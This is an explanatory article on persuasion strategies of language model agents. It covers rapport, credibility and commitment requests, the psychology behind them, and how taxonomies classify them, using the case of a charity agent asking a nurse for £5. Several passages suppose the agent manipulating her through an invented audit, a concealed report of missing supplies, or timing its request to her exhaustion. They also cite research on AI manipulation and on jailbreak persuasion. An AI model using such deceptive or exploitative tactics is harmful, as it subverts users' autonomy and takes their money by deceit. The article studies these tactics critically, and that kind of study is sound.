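# Persuasion strategies of language model agents and their basis in social psychology

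## Persuasion, compliance and language model agents

Persuasion is an attempt to use communication, without force, to change what someone believes, feels or does. Social psychologists have studied persuasion between people for about a century. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have also run experiments on persuasion by language models, some of them on agents. A language model agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps, using memory or tools.

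Suppose a flood-relief charity runs such an agent, and the agent writes to Maya, who replies that she has just finished a night shift at the hospital. The agent answers that night shifts sound exhausting, and that people who look after others for a living tend to understand what flooded families are going through. It mentions that an outside auditor found that 91p of every pound the charity raised last year went to relief. Then it asks whether she agrees that nobody should spend the winter in a flooded house. When she says yes, it asks for £5.

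The remark about night shifts is an example of rapport-building, which makes the target (the person the agent is trying to persuade) feel liked, understood or similar to the persuader. The auditor's figure is a credibility signal, which is anything in a message that suggests its source is expert or trustworthy. The question about the winter is a commitment request, because it gets Maya to say something now that makes her more likely to agree to the £5 later. These are three of the many persuasion strategies that researchers have listed. A persuasion strategy is a kind of move that a persuader chooses in order to set off a particular process in the target.

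### Attempts, outcomes and manipulation

Writers differ over whether "persuasion" means the attempt or the result. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, use it for any change in attitudes that follows from exposure to a communication. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, use it for an intentional attempt to change attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction. The second usage suits the study of machines better because it covers an agent's message before anyone knows whether it worked. Efficacy is then a separate measure of how much a strategy changes the target's belief or behaviour compared with a control.

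"Intentional" may seem an awkward word for software, so experimenters usually supply the intention themselves. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, for example, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) wrote a covert goal into the model's instructions, so they did not have to determine whether the model had intentions of its own.

Compliance is narrower than persuasion. Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, define it as acquiescence to a request. The request can be explicit, as when someone at the door asks for a donation, or implicit, as in a political advertisement that praises a candidate without mentioning voting. In both cases, the target recognises that she is being urged to respond, but she can comply without changing her mind. A donor may give because she now thinks well of the charity or because she is tired and wants the conversation to end, and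 the charity can't tell which from the payment.

People can also change their attitudes without changing their behaviour. A patient can accept everything a doctor tells him about tobacco, come to dislike smoking, and go on smoking. Psychologists usually define an attitude as a general evaluation of a person, object or issue. By the early 1970s, attitudes seemed to predict behaviour so poorly that some psychologists considered abandoning the concept. It survived because researchers identified some of the conditions under which attitudes do predict behaviour. Still, an experiment that records only opinions can't show whether anyone would act on them, so Akbulut and colleagues measured both opinions and behaviour. Their participants rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the model, and were then asked for a commitment in principle in one task and for money in another.

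Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving the target or bypassing their reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a subset of persuasion and contrast it with rational persuasion, in which the persuader is open about their goal and the target changes their mind only if they examine the evidence and find it sound. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is a form of manipulation. Coercion differs from both because it forcibly restricts the target's options, and nudging changes how a choice is laid out.

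If the agent told Maya that its own mother had been a nurse, or invented the auditor, it would be manipulating her even if she kept her £5. Akbulut and colleagues call the attempt itself a "process harm", because it tries to subvert her ability to decide for herself. In their account, an "outcome harm" follows only if the attempt succeeds and the change goes against her interests. By contrast, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

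"Bypassing" is the difficult part of the definition. Akbulut and colleagues count exploiting mental shortcuts as manipulation, but even a true and relevant credential can work as a mental shortcut for someone who is barely paying attention. Whether the auditor's figure influences Maya through her reasoning or bypasses it depends partly on how much thought she gives it.

### Arguments and cues

Petty and Cacioppo built the elaboration likelihood model around this variation in thought to make sense of conflicting findings. By the 1970s, almost every feature of a message or its source had increased persuasion in some experiments, made no difference in others and reduced it in still others. Even attributing a message to an expert had produced all three results.

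The elaboration likelihood model starts from the assumption that people want to hold correct attitudes but cannot examine every message that reaches them. Elaboration is how carefully a person thinks about the information relevant to an issue, on a continuum from no thought to working through every argument. It depends on the person's motivation and ability. Personal relevance and a general enjoyment of thinking raise motivation. Distraction, a hard-to-follow message and a lack of background knowledge all lower ability.

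When motivation and ability are both high, people take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. They weigh the arguments against what they already know, and the quality of those arguments decides whether they are persuaded. When either is low, people take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as who is speaking or how pleasant the speaker seems. A person who hears the US Treasury Secretary propose a tax reform might rework his own taxes under the new system and consult a lawyer. He might also take the peripheral route and favour the plan because he trusts the Secretary, or reject it because it is a tax.

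Petty and Cacioppo compare the central and peripheral routes to persuasion to two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and checks each option against what he remembers. The other does not know the material or does not care, so he uses rules of thumb, such as trying "b" because he has already marked "c" twice. The unprepared student may be thinking quite hard, but about exams in general rather than the question, so peripheral processing need not be unconscious. Central processing can still lead to wrong conclusions, since a person can think at length and be guided throughout by the view she started with.

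According to the model, attitudes that people form through the central route last longer, predict behaviour better and hold up better against later counterarguments than those formed through the peripheral route. The charity is therefore more likely to gain a lasting supporter through the central route, and a single payment of £5 through the peripheral one.

The same feature of a message can persuade people in different ways, which matters a good deal for language models. Someone making little effort to evaluate a message may rely on a simple rule about its source, such as "experts are usually right". *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* (2022) explains that when someone is making a lot of effort, the source can affect how the arguments themselves come across. The number of arguments can also serve as a cue. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant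 of Argument-Based Persuasion*, raised this problem with an earlier experiment by Shelly Chaiken that compared messages with two and six arguments. A listener can notice that there are many arguments without thinking about any of them. Their own experiment therefore used eight arguments in every message and varied their quality. Language models can produce many arguments with ease, and a reply with a dozen facts might persuade a careful reader through what the facts say but a hurried reader through how many there are.

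This flexibility is also the model's weakness. If expertise can act as a cue, bias thinking, or change how much thinking happens, the model can explain nearly any result after the fact. It makes a firm prediction only when the experimenter sets or measures the amount of elaboration independently. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) credited this model and the closely related heuristic-systematic model with inspiring most of the persuasion research of their day, but proposed replacing the two routes with a single process in which cues and arguments both serve as evidence for a conclusion. On either view, a researcher needs to know how much effort the target was making before saying why a strategy worked.

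### Why people resist

A persuasion attempt can fail because it is poor. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, distinguish this from motivated resistance, where people actively try to keep their current attitude. Two theories explain much of what researchers know about motivated resistance, and both are relevant to conversations with agents.

Persuasion knowledge is what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. Friestad and Wright (1994) introduced the idea in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* to explain how consumers handle advertising and selling. Its central mechanism is a change of meaning, in which people interpret a persuader's behaviour differently once they recognise it as a tactic. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (2024) gives the example of a restaurant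 whose online listing leaves out its hygiene grade. Customers who notice may put this down to a glitch, unless they know why a business might leave out a grade and so read it as concealment. In Maya's case, sympathy about the night shift is pleasant until she recognises it as the run-up to a request, after which it may count against the charity.

Persuasion knowledge affects a target's response only once she recognises that someone is trying to persuade her. Even then, she may not reject the message. Consumer researchers have found that thinking about a persuader's tactics can increase trust when the tactic is itself credible, so Maya might notice that the agent is citing an audit to win her over and think better of the agent for doing so.

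People learn about persuasion from salespeople and advertisements, and it is unclear how much of that knowledge carries over to software. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* points out that a change of medium alone can lead people to draw on different persuasion knowledge, even when the decision stays the same.

Reactance is the other source of resistance. Jack Brehm's theory holds that people value their freedom to choose and are motivated to restore it when they sense a threat to it. *When Visual Communication Backfires* describes this as a four-part causal chain that begins with a freedom and a threat to it, and identifies attempted persuasion as the threat that most concerns communication researchers. Reactance combines anger with counterarguing, and it can make people move away from the position in the message, which is called a boomerang effect. Fransen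 and colleagues note that this can happen even when people already agree with the message or would benefit from following it.

The freedoms at stake include the freedom not to commit to any position. A commitment request directly threatens that freedom, so it could irritate even a person who doesn't object to the cause.

The theories describe different triggers. Maya could recognise the agent's sympathy as a tactic without feeling pressured, or feel pressured by a sincere friend who was using no tactic. But the triggers often occur together. *This is Advertising! Effects of Disclosing Television Brand Placement on Adolescents* argues that a label on a sponsored programme helps viewers prepare their defences and can also make them feel restricted in what they may think, which gives them a reason to use those defences.

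### What an agent adds

Most of the classic experiments used a fixed message, such as a recorded speech, a leaflet or a printed advertisement. Language models can write such messages too. Noels and colleagues cite a large experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in which a single static message from a language model moved policy attitudes by about 6 percentage points compared with a control group.

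In a conversation, unlike in a leaflet, the persuader can respond to the target's replies. If Maya says that charities waste money, an agent can answer that objection, while a leaflet addresses it only if its writer anticipated it. The agent can also use what she reveals about herself, as with the night shift. It can stay consistent over a long exchange, which Noels and colleagues count among the strengths of these systems despite their known tendency to make things up.

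Memory lets an agent continue its persuasion over several days. It can get Maya to agree to a small request on Monday, then return on Thursday, remind her of what she said and ask for a monthly donation. Some strategies from social psychology depend on such a sequence. The foot-in-the-door technique, for example, which Freedman and Fraser studied in the 1960s, follows a small request with a larger one. A static message cannot be used to follow up on a person's answer in this way. An agent with the right tools could also take the payment immediately, leaving Maya less time to change her mind after agreeing.

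One agent can hold thousands of conversations at once, and in some experiments language models have already out-persuaded human experts. Their reach may be limited, however. Noels and colleagues report an estimate by Chen and colleagues that chatbots persuade voters about as well per person as video advertisements made by humans, but that the cost of getting voters to talk to a chatbot currently keeps the method from spreading as widely as broadcasting. Longer contact also gives the target more chances to spot a tactic or feel pushed.

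Many experiments test only part of this. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges with the model, and the election experiments by Lin and colleagues that Noels and colleagues describe used three rounds of dialogue. A study by Kumar and colleagues tests more of it, with agents that encouraged people to practise mindfulness over several weeks. Results from a ten-minute chat may not hold for an agent that talks to the same person again days later.

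### How researchers express an effect

Suppose the charity wants to know whether its agent works. It recruits 400 people and randomly assigns half to talk to the agent about flood relief and half to have a control conversation, which is about an unrelated, neutral topic such as films. Everyone rates the charity from 0 to 100 before and after their conversation, then gets a chance to donate. The numbers here are invented.

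| | Persuasive conversation | Control conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 200 | 200 |
| Average rating before | 50 | 50 |
| Average rating after | 58 | 52 |
| Number who donated | 60 (30%) | 40 (20%) |

Ratings rose by 8 points in the persuasive group and by 2 in the control group, so the effect of the persuasion is 6 points. Ratings in the control group may have risen because a friendly chat puts people in a generous mood or because answering the same question twice changes the answer.

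For donations, the effect is 30% minus 20%, or 10 percentage points. It is also a 50% increase, since 30 is one and a half times 20, and this is probably the figure a press release would use. Researchers often use "percentage points" for movement on a 0–100 attitude scale as well. A 6-point shift on such a scale is an average and does not mean that 6 people in 100 changed sides.

A 6-point shift on this scale is hard to compare with a shift on a seven-point scale. A standardised effect size makes such shifts comparable by dividing the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average. If the standard deviation here is 24, the effect is 6 ÷ 24 = 0.25. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the persuasive group is then above about 60% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

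Petty and colleagues reported attitudes in a related unit, standard scores, which give each person's distance from the overall average in standard deviations. Across all students, those who believed a message came from an expert source averaged 0.21, and those who believed it came from a high-school class averaged −0.21, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. But the expert source made a reliable difference only among students whom the proposal would not affect, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts.

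An effect size also depends on what the control group did. Petty and colleagues added a group of 18 students who heard no message and only gave their opinions in a survey. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards to read that favoured one option, as the model did. Their comparison therefore measures what talking to the model adds to reading one-sided material. A control group that chatted about films would instead let researchers measure the effect of the whole persuasive conversation.

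## How persuasion strategies are classified

When the charity's agent tells Maya that night shifts sound exhausting, one researcher might classify the remark as liking, another as alliance building, and another might record no strategy at all. Each could be following a published list correctly. The lists differ mainly in whether they sort strategies by the persuader's words, by the processes those words set off in the target, or by whether the move is ethical. What a count of strategies means therefore depends on the list used. A count of wordings, for example, describes what an agent wrote but doesn't explain why anyone believed it.

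### Sorting by what the persuader says

In 1967, the sociologists Gerald Marwell and David Schmitt drew up an influential early list of sixteen persuasion techniques, which they illustrated with ways to get a teenager called Dick to study more. His parents could promise him a bigger allowance, threaten to keep the car from him, or be especially friendly before raising the subject. They could also remind him how much they had saved for his education (debt), or tell him that a mature, intelligent person like him would naturally want to study (altercasting).

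Several of these techniques need power that a stranger lacks, such as parents' control over an allowance and a car. The charity's agent controls nothing that Maya depends on. Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) note in *Social Influence across conversational contexts* that Marwell and Schmitt worked from a theory of social power, and that critics found the list too dependent on context. The list's "expertise" label can also mislead, because it covers telling Dick that good grades lead to good jobs, a claim about consequences that doesn't require an expert.

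For *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired online workers and asked one of each pair to persuade the other to give part of their pay to Save the Children. They collected 1,017 dialogues, now known as the PersuasionForGood corpus. Four research assistants drafted categories of persuasion strategies from persuasion theory and a few sample dialogues, then coded 300 dialogues sentence by sentence.

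Seven of their ten strategies are appeals: logical appeal, emotion appeal, credibility appeal, foot-in-the-door, personal story, self-modelling (the persuader promises to donate too) and donation information (how the payment works). The other three are inquiries, which ask whether the target has heard of the charity, what she thinks of it, or about her own experience, as in "Do you have kids?" Greetings, thanks and comments on what the target has said count as non-strategy, and so does the request for a donation, because every conversation had to contain one. The assistants coded 4,313 sentences, of which 1,737 fell outside the ten strategies.

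Coding sentences one at a time works badly for a strategy that depends on a sequence. Wang and colleagues define foot-in-the-door as a sequence of requests, which is the usual definition, but their examples include the remark that "even a small help is a lot". In their sample dialogue, the sentence with this label is about how far small sums go in poor countries, and it comes just before the persuader asks for the full payment. Neither the remark nor the labelled sentence makes a small request first. Social psychologists study such remarks as a separate technique, called legitimising paltry contributions, so a count of this label does not show how often persuaders used a small request to gain commitment.

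In *Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasion Strategies*, Chen and Yang (2021) wanted a list of strategies that would work across several sites. They used written requests from the lending platform Kiva and two Reddit forums, where people ask strangers for loans or free pizza. They divided eight strategies into two groups: commitment, emotion, politeness, reciprocity and scarcity, which let readers rely on simple rules, and credibility, evidence and impact, which require readers to weigh the merits.

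This division uses the two routes of the elaboration likelihood model but ties each route to a type of wording, whereas in the model a credential can persuade through either route. Chen and Yang also classify a poster's remark that there is a Pizza Hut nearby as evidence, though such a remark gives readers little to think deeply about. Their groups are better read as guesses about how a typical reader would respond.

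### Sorting by what happens in the target

Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist, classified the target's response instead. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) looks back on his model of three processes, which he developed half a century earlier and first tested on persuasive communication. In compliance, a person accepts influence to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid a punishment. In identification, she accepts it to maintain a relationship that matters to how she sees herself. In internalisation, she accepts it because the content fits her own values.

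Kelman meant his model to separate superficial, temporary changes from lasting ones. Compliance depends on the persuader's control over rewards and punishments, and tends to last only while the persuader is watching. Identification depends on the persuader's attractiveness and lasts as long as the relationship matters. Internalisation depends on credibility, and the change becomes part of the person's own beliefs.

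Kelman's "compliance" is narrower than Cialdini and Goldstein's. A donor who gives because she has come to care about floods has complied in their sense, but in Kelman's sense she has internalised the message. Suppose three people each give £5 after reading the same words from the agent, one because she wants its approval, one because she feels close to it, and one because she is convinced. The three transcripts could be identical, so to tell the motives apart a researcher would have to see what the donors do later, for instance when nobody will know whether they gave.

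Robert Cialdini's principles also concern the target, but they describe motives for saying yes. People return favours (reciprocity), follow what others do (social proof), defer to authority, value what is running out (scarcity), and agree more readily with people they like. They also try to act in line with what they have already said or done (commitment and consistency). In 2016, Cialdini added a seventh principle, unity, which concerns a shared identity, such as belonging to the same family or coming from the same town.

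*Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computational research on persuasion, connects the original six principles to older work on cognitive dissonance, conformity and obedience. This connection helps explain why the principles cover people's reasons for going along with requests but mostly leave out persuasion by good arguments. If Maya reads an argument for flood defences and is persuaded because it is sound, none of the seven principles describes what persuaded her.

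### Sorting by ethics

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists 40 persuasion techniques under 13 broader strategies. The paper is about defeating the safeguards of language models, but other researchers have since used the list to study what models write to people. The list includes both ethical and unethical techniques, which Zeng and colleagues distinguish by whether the recipient suffers negative effects.

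Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, adapted the list for their experiments. They split "exploiting weakness" into three techniques, which brought the total to 42, and classified 31 as aligned and 11 as misaligned. The misaligned techniques are either distortive, such as false information and false promises, or coercive, such as threats and making someone dependent on the persuader.

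Muir and colleagues took persuasion techniques from 34 articles and kept those that appeared in several kinds of conversation. Their classification, Social Influence across Conversational Contexts, groups 42 techniques under seven strategies: rapport and liking, negotiating, appeals to emotion, appeals to logic, appeals to authority, social proof, and pressure. They then asked 164 people in the UK to imagine a persuader who wanted their money, their unpaid work or their help with something illegal. Participants rated 40 of the techniques from 1 to 7 on five scales, one of which ran from persuasion at 1, through manipulation at 4, to coercion at 7.

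| Technique | Persuasion (1) to coercion (7) | Harm | Expected effectiveness | Lack of choice | Hidden intent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Be friendly and helpful | 2.96 | 2.11 | 4.23 | 2.94 | 5.06 |
| Refer to personal credentials | 3.04 | 2.95 | 3.14 | 3.25 | 3.60 |
| Remind of commitments | 4.06 | 3.44 | 3.97 | 4.18 | 2.99 |
| Refer to a superior | 4.76 | 3.92 | 3.47 | 3.96 | 3.01 |
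| Threats | 6.60 | 6.17 | 2.70 | 4.31 | 1.71 |

Of all 40 techniques, participants rated being friendly and helpful the least harmful, the most effective, and the best at hiding what the persuader wants. Reminding people of a commitment seemed to leave them about as little choice as intimidation, which scored 4.12. The taxonomy groups the two authority techniques together, but participants judged citing the persuader's own credentials much more favorably than appealing to a boss.

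Muir and colleagues then used the ratings to group the techniques statistically. Eighteen techniques fell mainly into a persuasion group and twelve into a group that mixed manipulation with coercion, while ten could have gone in either. Participants gave the persuasion group a higher average hidden-intent score (4.12) than the other group (2.53). This is nearly the reverse of how many philosophers describe the two, with manipulation as covert and persuasion as open.

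"Make a request" averaged 3.52, close to the midpoint that stands for manipulation, but its ratings varied more than those of any other technique on that scale. Some people evidently thought of a polite request and others of an order, so few of them may have had manipulation in mind. The effectiveness scores are guesses about an imagined conversation between people. Muir and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of only 0.42 between how persuasive messages seem and how persuasive they are.

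Experts and the public can also disagree. Wei and colleagues class negative emotion appeals, including guilt, as aligned techniques. In the Bath study, 130 of 160 ratings of guilt fell into the manipulative-coercive group. Wei and colleagues also class priming as aligned, although their definition includes the "often unconscious" activation of thoughts, which is close to "bypassing reasoning".

### Where rapport, credibility and commitment fall

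No two of the schemes place all three strategies in the same way.

| Scheme | Rapport-building | Credibility signal | Commitment request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marwell and Schmitt | Liking | Expertise (poor fit) | None; debt is closest |
| Kelman | Leads to identification | Leads to internalisation | No clear place |
| Cialdini | Liking, unity | Authority | Commitment and consistency |
| Wang and colleagues | Personal inquiry, in part | Credibility appeal | Foot-in-the-door |
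| Chen and Yang | Politeness, in part | Credibility | None |
| Zeng and colleagues | Alliance building, complimenting, shared values | Expert endorsement, authority endorsement | Foot-in-the-door, public commitment |
| Muir and colleagues | Rapport and liking | Appeals to authority | None; reminding of commitments is closest |

Commitment requests fit worst. They create an obligation, whereas debt and reminders draw on one the target already has. "Public commitment" in the Zeng list means getting someone to state or write down a commitment in public, so a yes that Maya types in a private chat does not qualify. That yes is also hard to call foot-in-the-door, unless agreeing with a statement counts as granting a small request.

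The PersuasionForGood scheme barely captures rapport-building. A coder would probably treat sympathy about a night shift as a comment on what Maya had said, and so label it non-strategy. A researcher using this corpus would therefore underestimate how often persuaders build rapport.

The Zeng credibility techniques in the table involve citing someone else. The list has no entry for persuaders who mention their own qualifications, and none of the seven schemes has an entry for a confident tone. That gap is a problem for research on language models, which can sound confident on any subject.

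The same word can also mean different things in different classifications. Cialdini uses "reciprocity" for the pull to return a favour, while Chen and Yang use it for a borrower's promise to repay with interest. In Wei and colleagues' version of the list, it means adapting to the target's arguments or style of speech, which is closer to rapport-building. Their list has a separate entry for doing someone a favour in the hope of a return.

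### One conversation under two schemes

Suppose the agent sends Maya six messages. It first thanks her for replying. The next three messages are the ones described earlier: the sympathy about night shifts and people who look after others, the auditor's figure of 91p, and the question about the winter, to which she says yes. In the fifth, it tells her that the charity has already put £50,000 of its own reserves into drying out homes. In the sixth, it says that £5 hires a dehumidifier for a day and asks her for £5.

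| What the agent does | Chen and Yang's label | Cialdini's principle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thanks her for replying | Politeness | None |
| Sympathises about night shifts | None | Liking |
| Quotes the auditor's figure | Credibility and evidence | Authority |
| Asks if she agrees about the winter | None | Commitment and consistency |
| Mentions the charity's £50,000 | Commitment | Social proof, weakly |
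| Says what £5 buys and asks for it | Impact | Commitment and consistency |

The thanks are ordinary courtesy. Chen and Yang label them because they count any polite language in a request as a strategy, but none of Cialdini's principles covers good manners. Being thanked might make Maya like the agent slightly more. Correct spelling might do the same, and a principle broad enough to include both would apply to almost everything in a message.

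Chen and Yang's scheme has no label for the sympathy because they built it for posts, whose writers have not yet heard from the reader and so have nothing to sympathise with. In Cialdini's scheme, the sympathy is an appeal to liking. The second half of the message, about people who look after others, also gives Maya a flattering role that she would have to live up to, which Marwell and Schmitt would call altercasting.

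The auditor's figure combines two strategies, stating a concrete fact (91p) and citing an auditor as a reason to trust it. A coder who can choose only one label per sentence has to drop one. Cialdini's authority principle covers only the appeal to the auditor. If Maya compares 91p with what other charities spend and is impressed, she is weighing evidence, which Cialdini's list doesn't include.

The question about the winter and the £50,000 show the two meanings of "commitment". Chen and Yang apply the word to persuaders who announce what they will do or defend what they have done, such as a Kiva lender who has just lent to a doughnut shop. In Cialdini's principle, the target makes the commitment. Someone who used Chen and Yang's label to count requests for commitment in Cialdini's sense would therefore count the £50,000 and miss Maya's yes. Under Cialdini, the charity's spending is at most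 weak social proof, since it shows only one giver, who has a stake in the appeal.

The two labels for the final request differ in whether they depend on earlier messages. Chen and Yang's label is impact, because the message describes what £5 would do. Cialdini's label is consistency, because Maya said yes two messages earlier. If the agent had never asked about the winter, the consistency label would not apply, even if the final message were worded identically. Even with the earlier yes, the label is a conjecture about Maya, who may pay simply because £5 is not much.

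### When a strategy becomes manipulation

These labels do not show whether the agent manipulated Maya. If the list is broad enough, they do not even distinguish persuasion from ordinary help. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday conversations with five language models without instructing the models to persuade anyone. Using the Zeng list, they found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 model replies. In their opening example, a depressed student learns that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode. They count this as social proof, though it might just be a kind thing to say. They also note that the presence of a technique does not show that a message persuades.

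Showing that the agent deceived Maya or bypassed her reasoning requires evidence beyond the strategy's label. It is enough to show that the agent's influence depended on a falsehood, on something it concealed, or on a vulnerability it exploited.

If there was no audit, the agent's message would still count as credibility and evidence under Chen and Yang's scheme, and Maya would have a false belief. Whether anyone deceived her depends on what the persuader knew. Wei and colleagues call an unsupported claim deception when the model recognises that it has no support, and hallucination when it does not. An invented audit misleads Maya equally in both cases. But a hallucinated audit would count as manipulation only if the charity knew that its agent made up figures and let it continue.

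Concealment is harder to judge, because every persuader leaves things out. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) studies models that influence a target by choosing what to reveal, without deception. It builds on an economic theory called Bayesian persuasion. Suppose a donor believes that 30 of every 100 charities are well run, and gives to any charity with at least a 50% chance of being well run. With no further information she gives to none, and with full information she gives to 30. If the charities design a test that all 30 good ones pass, along with 30 of the other 70, a charity that passes has a 30 in 60 chance of being well run, so she gives to all 60.

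This donor knows how the test works and can allow for it, so nobody has deceived her, even though the charities gain from telling her less. Maya would be in a different position if the auditor had also reported that half of the relief supplies went missing and the agent left that out. The 91p figure would still be true, but the agent would be relying on her not knowing something that would probably have changed her answer. The same applies if the agent hides that it is software, or that a friendly chat exists to raise money, provided that knowing this would have changed her answer.

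A transcript may not show that an agent exploited a vulnerability. Muir and colleagues cite Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation as covertly targeting weak points in how a person makes decisions. Suppose the charity's records show that people give more when they are too tired to think, so the agent waits until the end of Maya's shift to ask. Its expressions of sympathy would read exactly the same. The evidence would be in its instructions or memory, or in a pattern across many conversations, such as asking sooner whenever someone mentions being exhausted.

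The test also produces different classifications from an ethical list. Participants in the Bath study rated stating the terms of a contract well towards coercion, at 5.04, but someone who accurately tells a tenant what he signed hasn't hidden anything or tricked anyone. A threat is coercion, and is usually made openly. Conversely, sorting techniques by whether the recipient suffers could clear an agent that invents an auditor to get £5 from Maya for a charity. She can spare the money, and the charity uses it well to get flooded families a dehumidifier, but the agent has still manipulated her.

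## When rapport makes people more likely to agree

Before the charity's agent asks Maya for money, it sympathises with her about her night shift. Experiments in which people persuade other people give some reason to expect this to help, but in most of them the persuader wanted a small, immediate favour. There is much less evidence that rapport changes people's beliefs.

Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal (1990), in *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates*, divide rapport into mutual attentiveness, positivity and coordination. Roughly, two people are attentive when each focuses on the other, positive when both are friendly, and coordinated when their replies fit together and neither keeps talking over the other. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal propose that attentiveness stays important throughout a relationship, while positivity matters more than coordination early on and less later. Two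 old friends might therefore be quite rude to each other without losing rapport, but a fundraiser who has just met Maya could not be rude to her without losing it.

Rapport in this sense exists between two people, and compliance experiments rarely measure it. Instead, a persuader makes one friendly move, such as giving a compliment, and the experimenter counts how many people then agree to a request. Researchers propose different processes to explain how different moves increase agreement.

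### Similarity

Having something in common can make two people feel that they belong together, which brings some warmth. The psychologist Fritz Heider called this sense of belonging together a unit relationship. Burger, Messian and colleagues (2004), in *What a Coincidence!*, tested whether even a meaningless similarity would make people more likely to agree to a request. Each participant, a woman who had come for a study of astrology and personality, sat beside another woman who was posing as a participant but worked for the experimenters and had peeked at her date of birth. In half the sessions, the second woman claimed to have the same birthday. In the corridor afterwards, she asked the participant to review an eight-page essay for her. When she had claimed the same birthday, 62% of participants agreed, compared with 34% when she had not.

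A birthday is irrelevant to whether an essay deserves an hour of anyone's time, so these participants were probably following a rule of thumb. Two further experiments in the same paper narrow down the rule. In one, students learned that they and the requester both had "type E" fingerprints. The great majority agreed to review the essay when they heard that only 2% of people have this type. When they heard that 80% do, about half agreed, which was not reliably more than in a group who heard nothing about fingerprints.

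In the other experiment, a volunteer outside the laboratory collected money for a sick girl. Participants gave more if the volunteer's badge showed their own first name, but not if the girl had that name. This result suggests that the charity would probably gain little by telling Maya that one of the flooded families has a daughter called Maya.

### Talking before asking

In 1990 the psychologist Daniel Howard had callers for a hunger charity ask people how they were feeling and respond to the answer before asking them to buy some cookies. Far more people bought them than when the caller made the request straight away. Howard attributed this to consistency, since someone who has just said that she feels fine may be embarrassed to refuse help to people who don't.

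Kelly Aune and Michael Basil suspected that asking people how they feel makes them more likely to agree to a request because it creates a sense of closeness. On a university campus in 1994, they had a collector ask some students directly for a donation, and 5 of 51 gave. She asked a second group how they felt before requesting the donation, and 13 of 51 gave. She asked a third group whether they studied there and said that she did too, and 24 of 51 gave.

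The Polish psychologist Dariusz Dolinski pointed out that in both studies the experimental groups had also taken part in a conversation, while the control groups had only listened. In 2001 he and his colleagues separated the two explanations with eight groups of 50 students. A young woman collecting for children with special needs either spoke without waiting for replies, or asked a question and responded to the answer. With either approach, she did or did not bring up the student's mood and their shared identity as students.

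In the dialogue groups, 31% of people gave, compared with 11% in the monologue groups. Mentioning mood or shared identity in a monologue made no reliable difference. The extra time a dialogue takes does not seem to explain the result either. The shortest kind of dialogue lasted 16 seconds on average and 36% gave, while the longest kind of monologue lasted 21 seconds on average and 12% gave.

Dolinski proposes that people mostly converse with acquaintances and mostly get announcements from strangers, so a brief dialogue leads them to treat a stranger as an acquaintance. Burger and Caldwell (2011) describe a rule of thumb that would produce the same behaviour: agree to requests from friends. In Burger's earlier experiments, people were more likely to comply with a stranger's request after a short conversation with them, or after simply spending time near them. If this is right, the remark about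 night shifts may help the agent more because it responds to something Maya wrote than because it is sympathetic.

### Praise

Flattery is praise, accurate or not, that someone gives to be liked and to benefit from it. It works on its targets because they want to believe the praise. Onlookers don't have this motive, and Roos Vonk found in 2002 that they liked flatterers less than the targets did.

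*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) is a meta-analysis of experiments on ingratiation, which includes flattery, agreeing with someone's opinions and other ways of getting oneself liked. It is mainly useful for identifying what changes the effect, such as whether the target or a bystander is judging the flatterer, and whether the flatterer ranks below or above the target.

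A later meta-analysis of influence at work, by Chad Higgins and colleagues in 2003, found that ingratiation correlated with ratings and career outcomes at 0.33 in laboratory studies and 0.21 in field studies. The field correlation accounts for about 4% of the variation in how people fared. In structured job interviews, tactics aimed at the interviewer, such as compliments, correlated with interview ratings at only 0.13, half as strongly as candidates' self-promotion.

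These studies measured evaluations, and a favorable evaluation doesn't always lead to agreement. Howard and two other colleagues measured something closer to compliance, treating a remembered name as a small compliment. A professor met students individually the day after their first class, addressed some by name and told others he had forgotten theirs, then offered them cookies for 25 cents. Of the students he addressed by name, 77% bought some, compared with 38% of the others.

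The gap remained when the cookies were in another room and the professor could not see who paid (64% against 25%), which makes it less likely that students bought them to please someone who would grade them. In an earlier version of the experiment, the effect was strongest among students who had just failed at a puzzle, which would fit with people valuing a compliment more when they doubt themselves.

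Praise can also make people more likely to agree without making them like whoever gives it. Macmillan's textbook figure *The effect of self-perception processes on compliance* shows the results of a 2003 experiment in which people who had received a compliment for being thoughtful and caring were more likely to agree to give their time. The proposed explanation is that they came to see themselves as caring and acted accordingly. When the agent tells Maya that people who look after others understand flooded families, it could have this effect even if she finds the agent tiresome.

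### Self-disclosure, mimicry and listening

Sharing something personal signals trust, and people tend to like those who trust them. In a 1994 meta-analysis, Nancy Collins and Lynn Miller found three links between self-disclosure and liking. People like those who make intimate disclosures more than those who make superficial ones, by about 0.3 standard deviations. They also like someone more after confiding in them, by a similar amount. The largest link, at about 0.7 standard deviations, is that people disclose more to those they already like.

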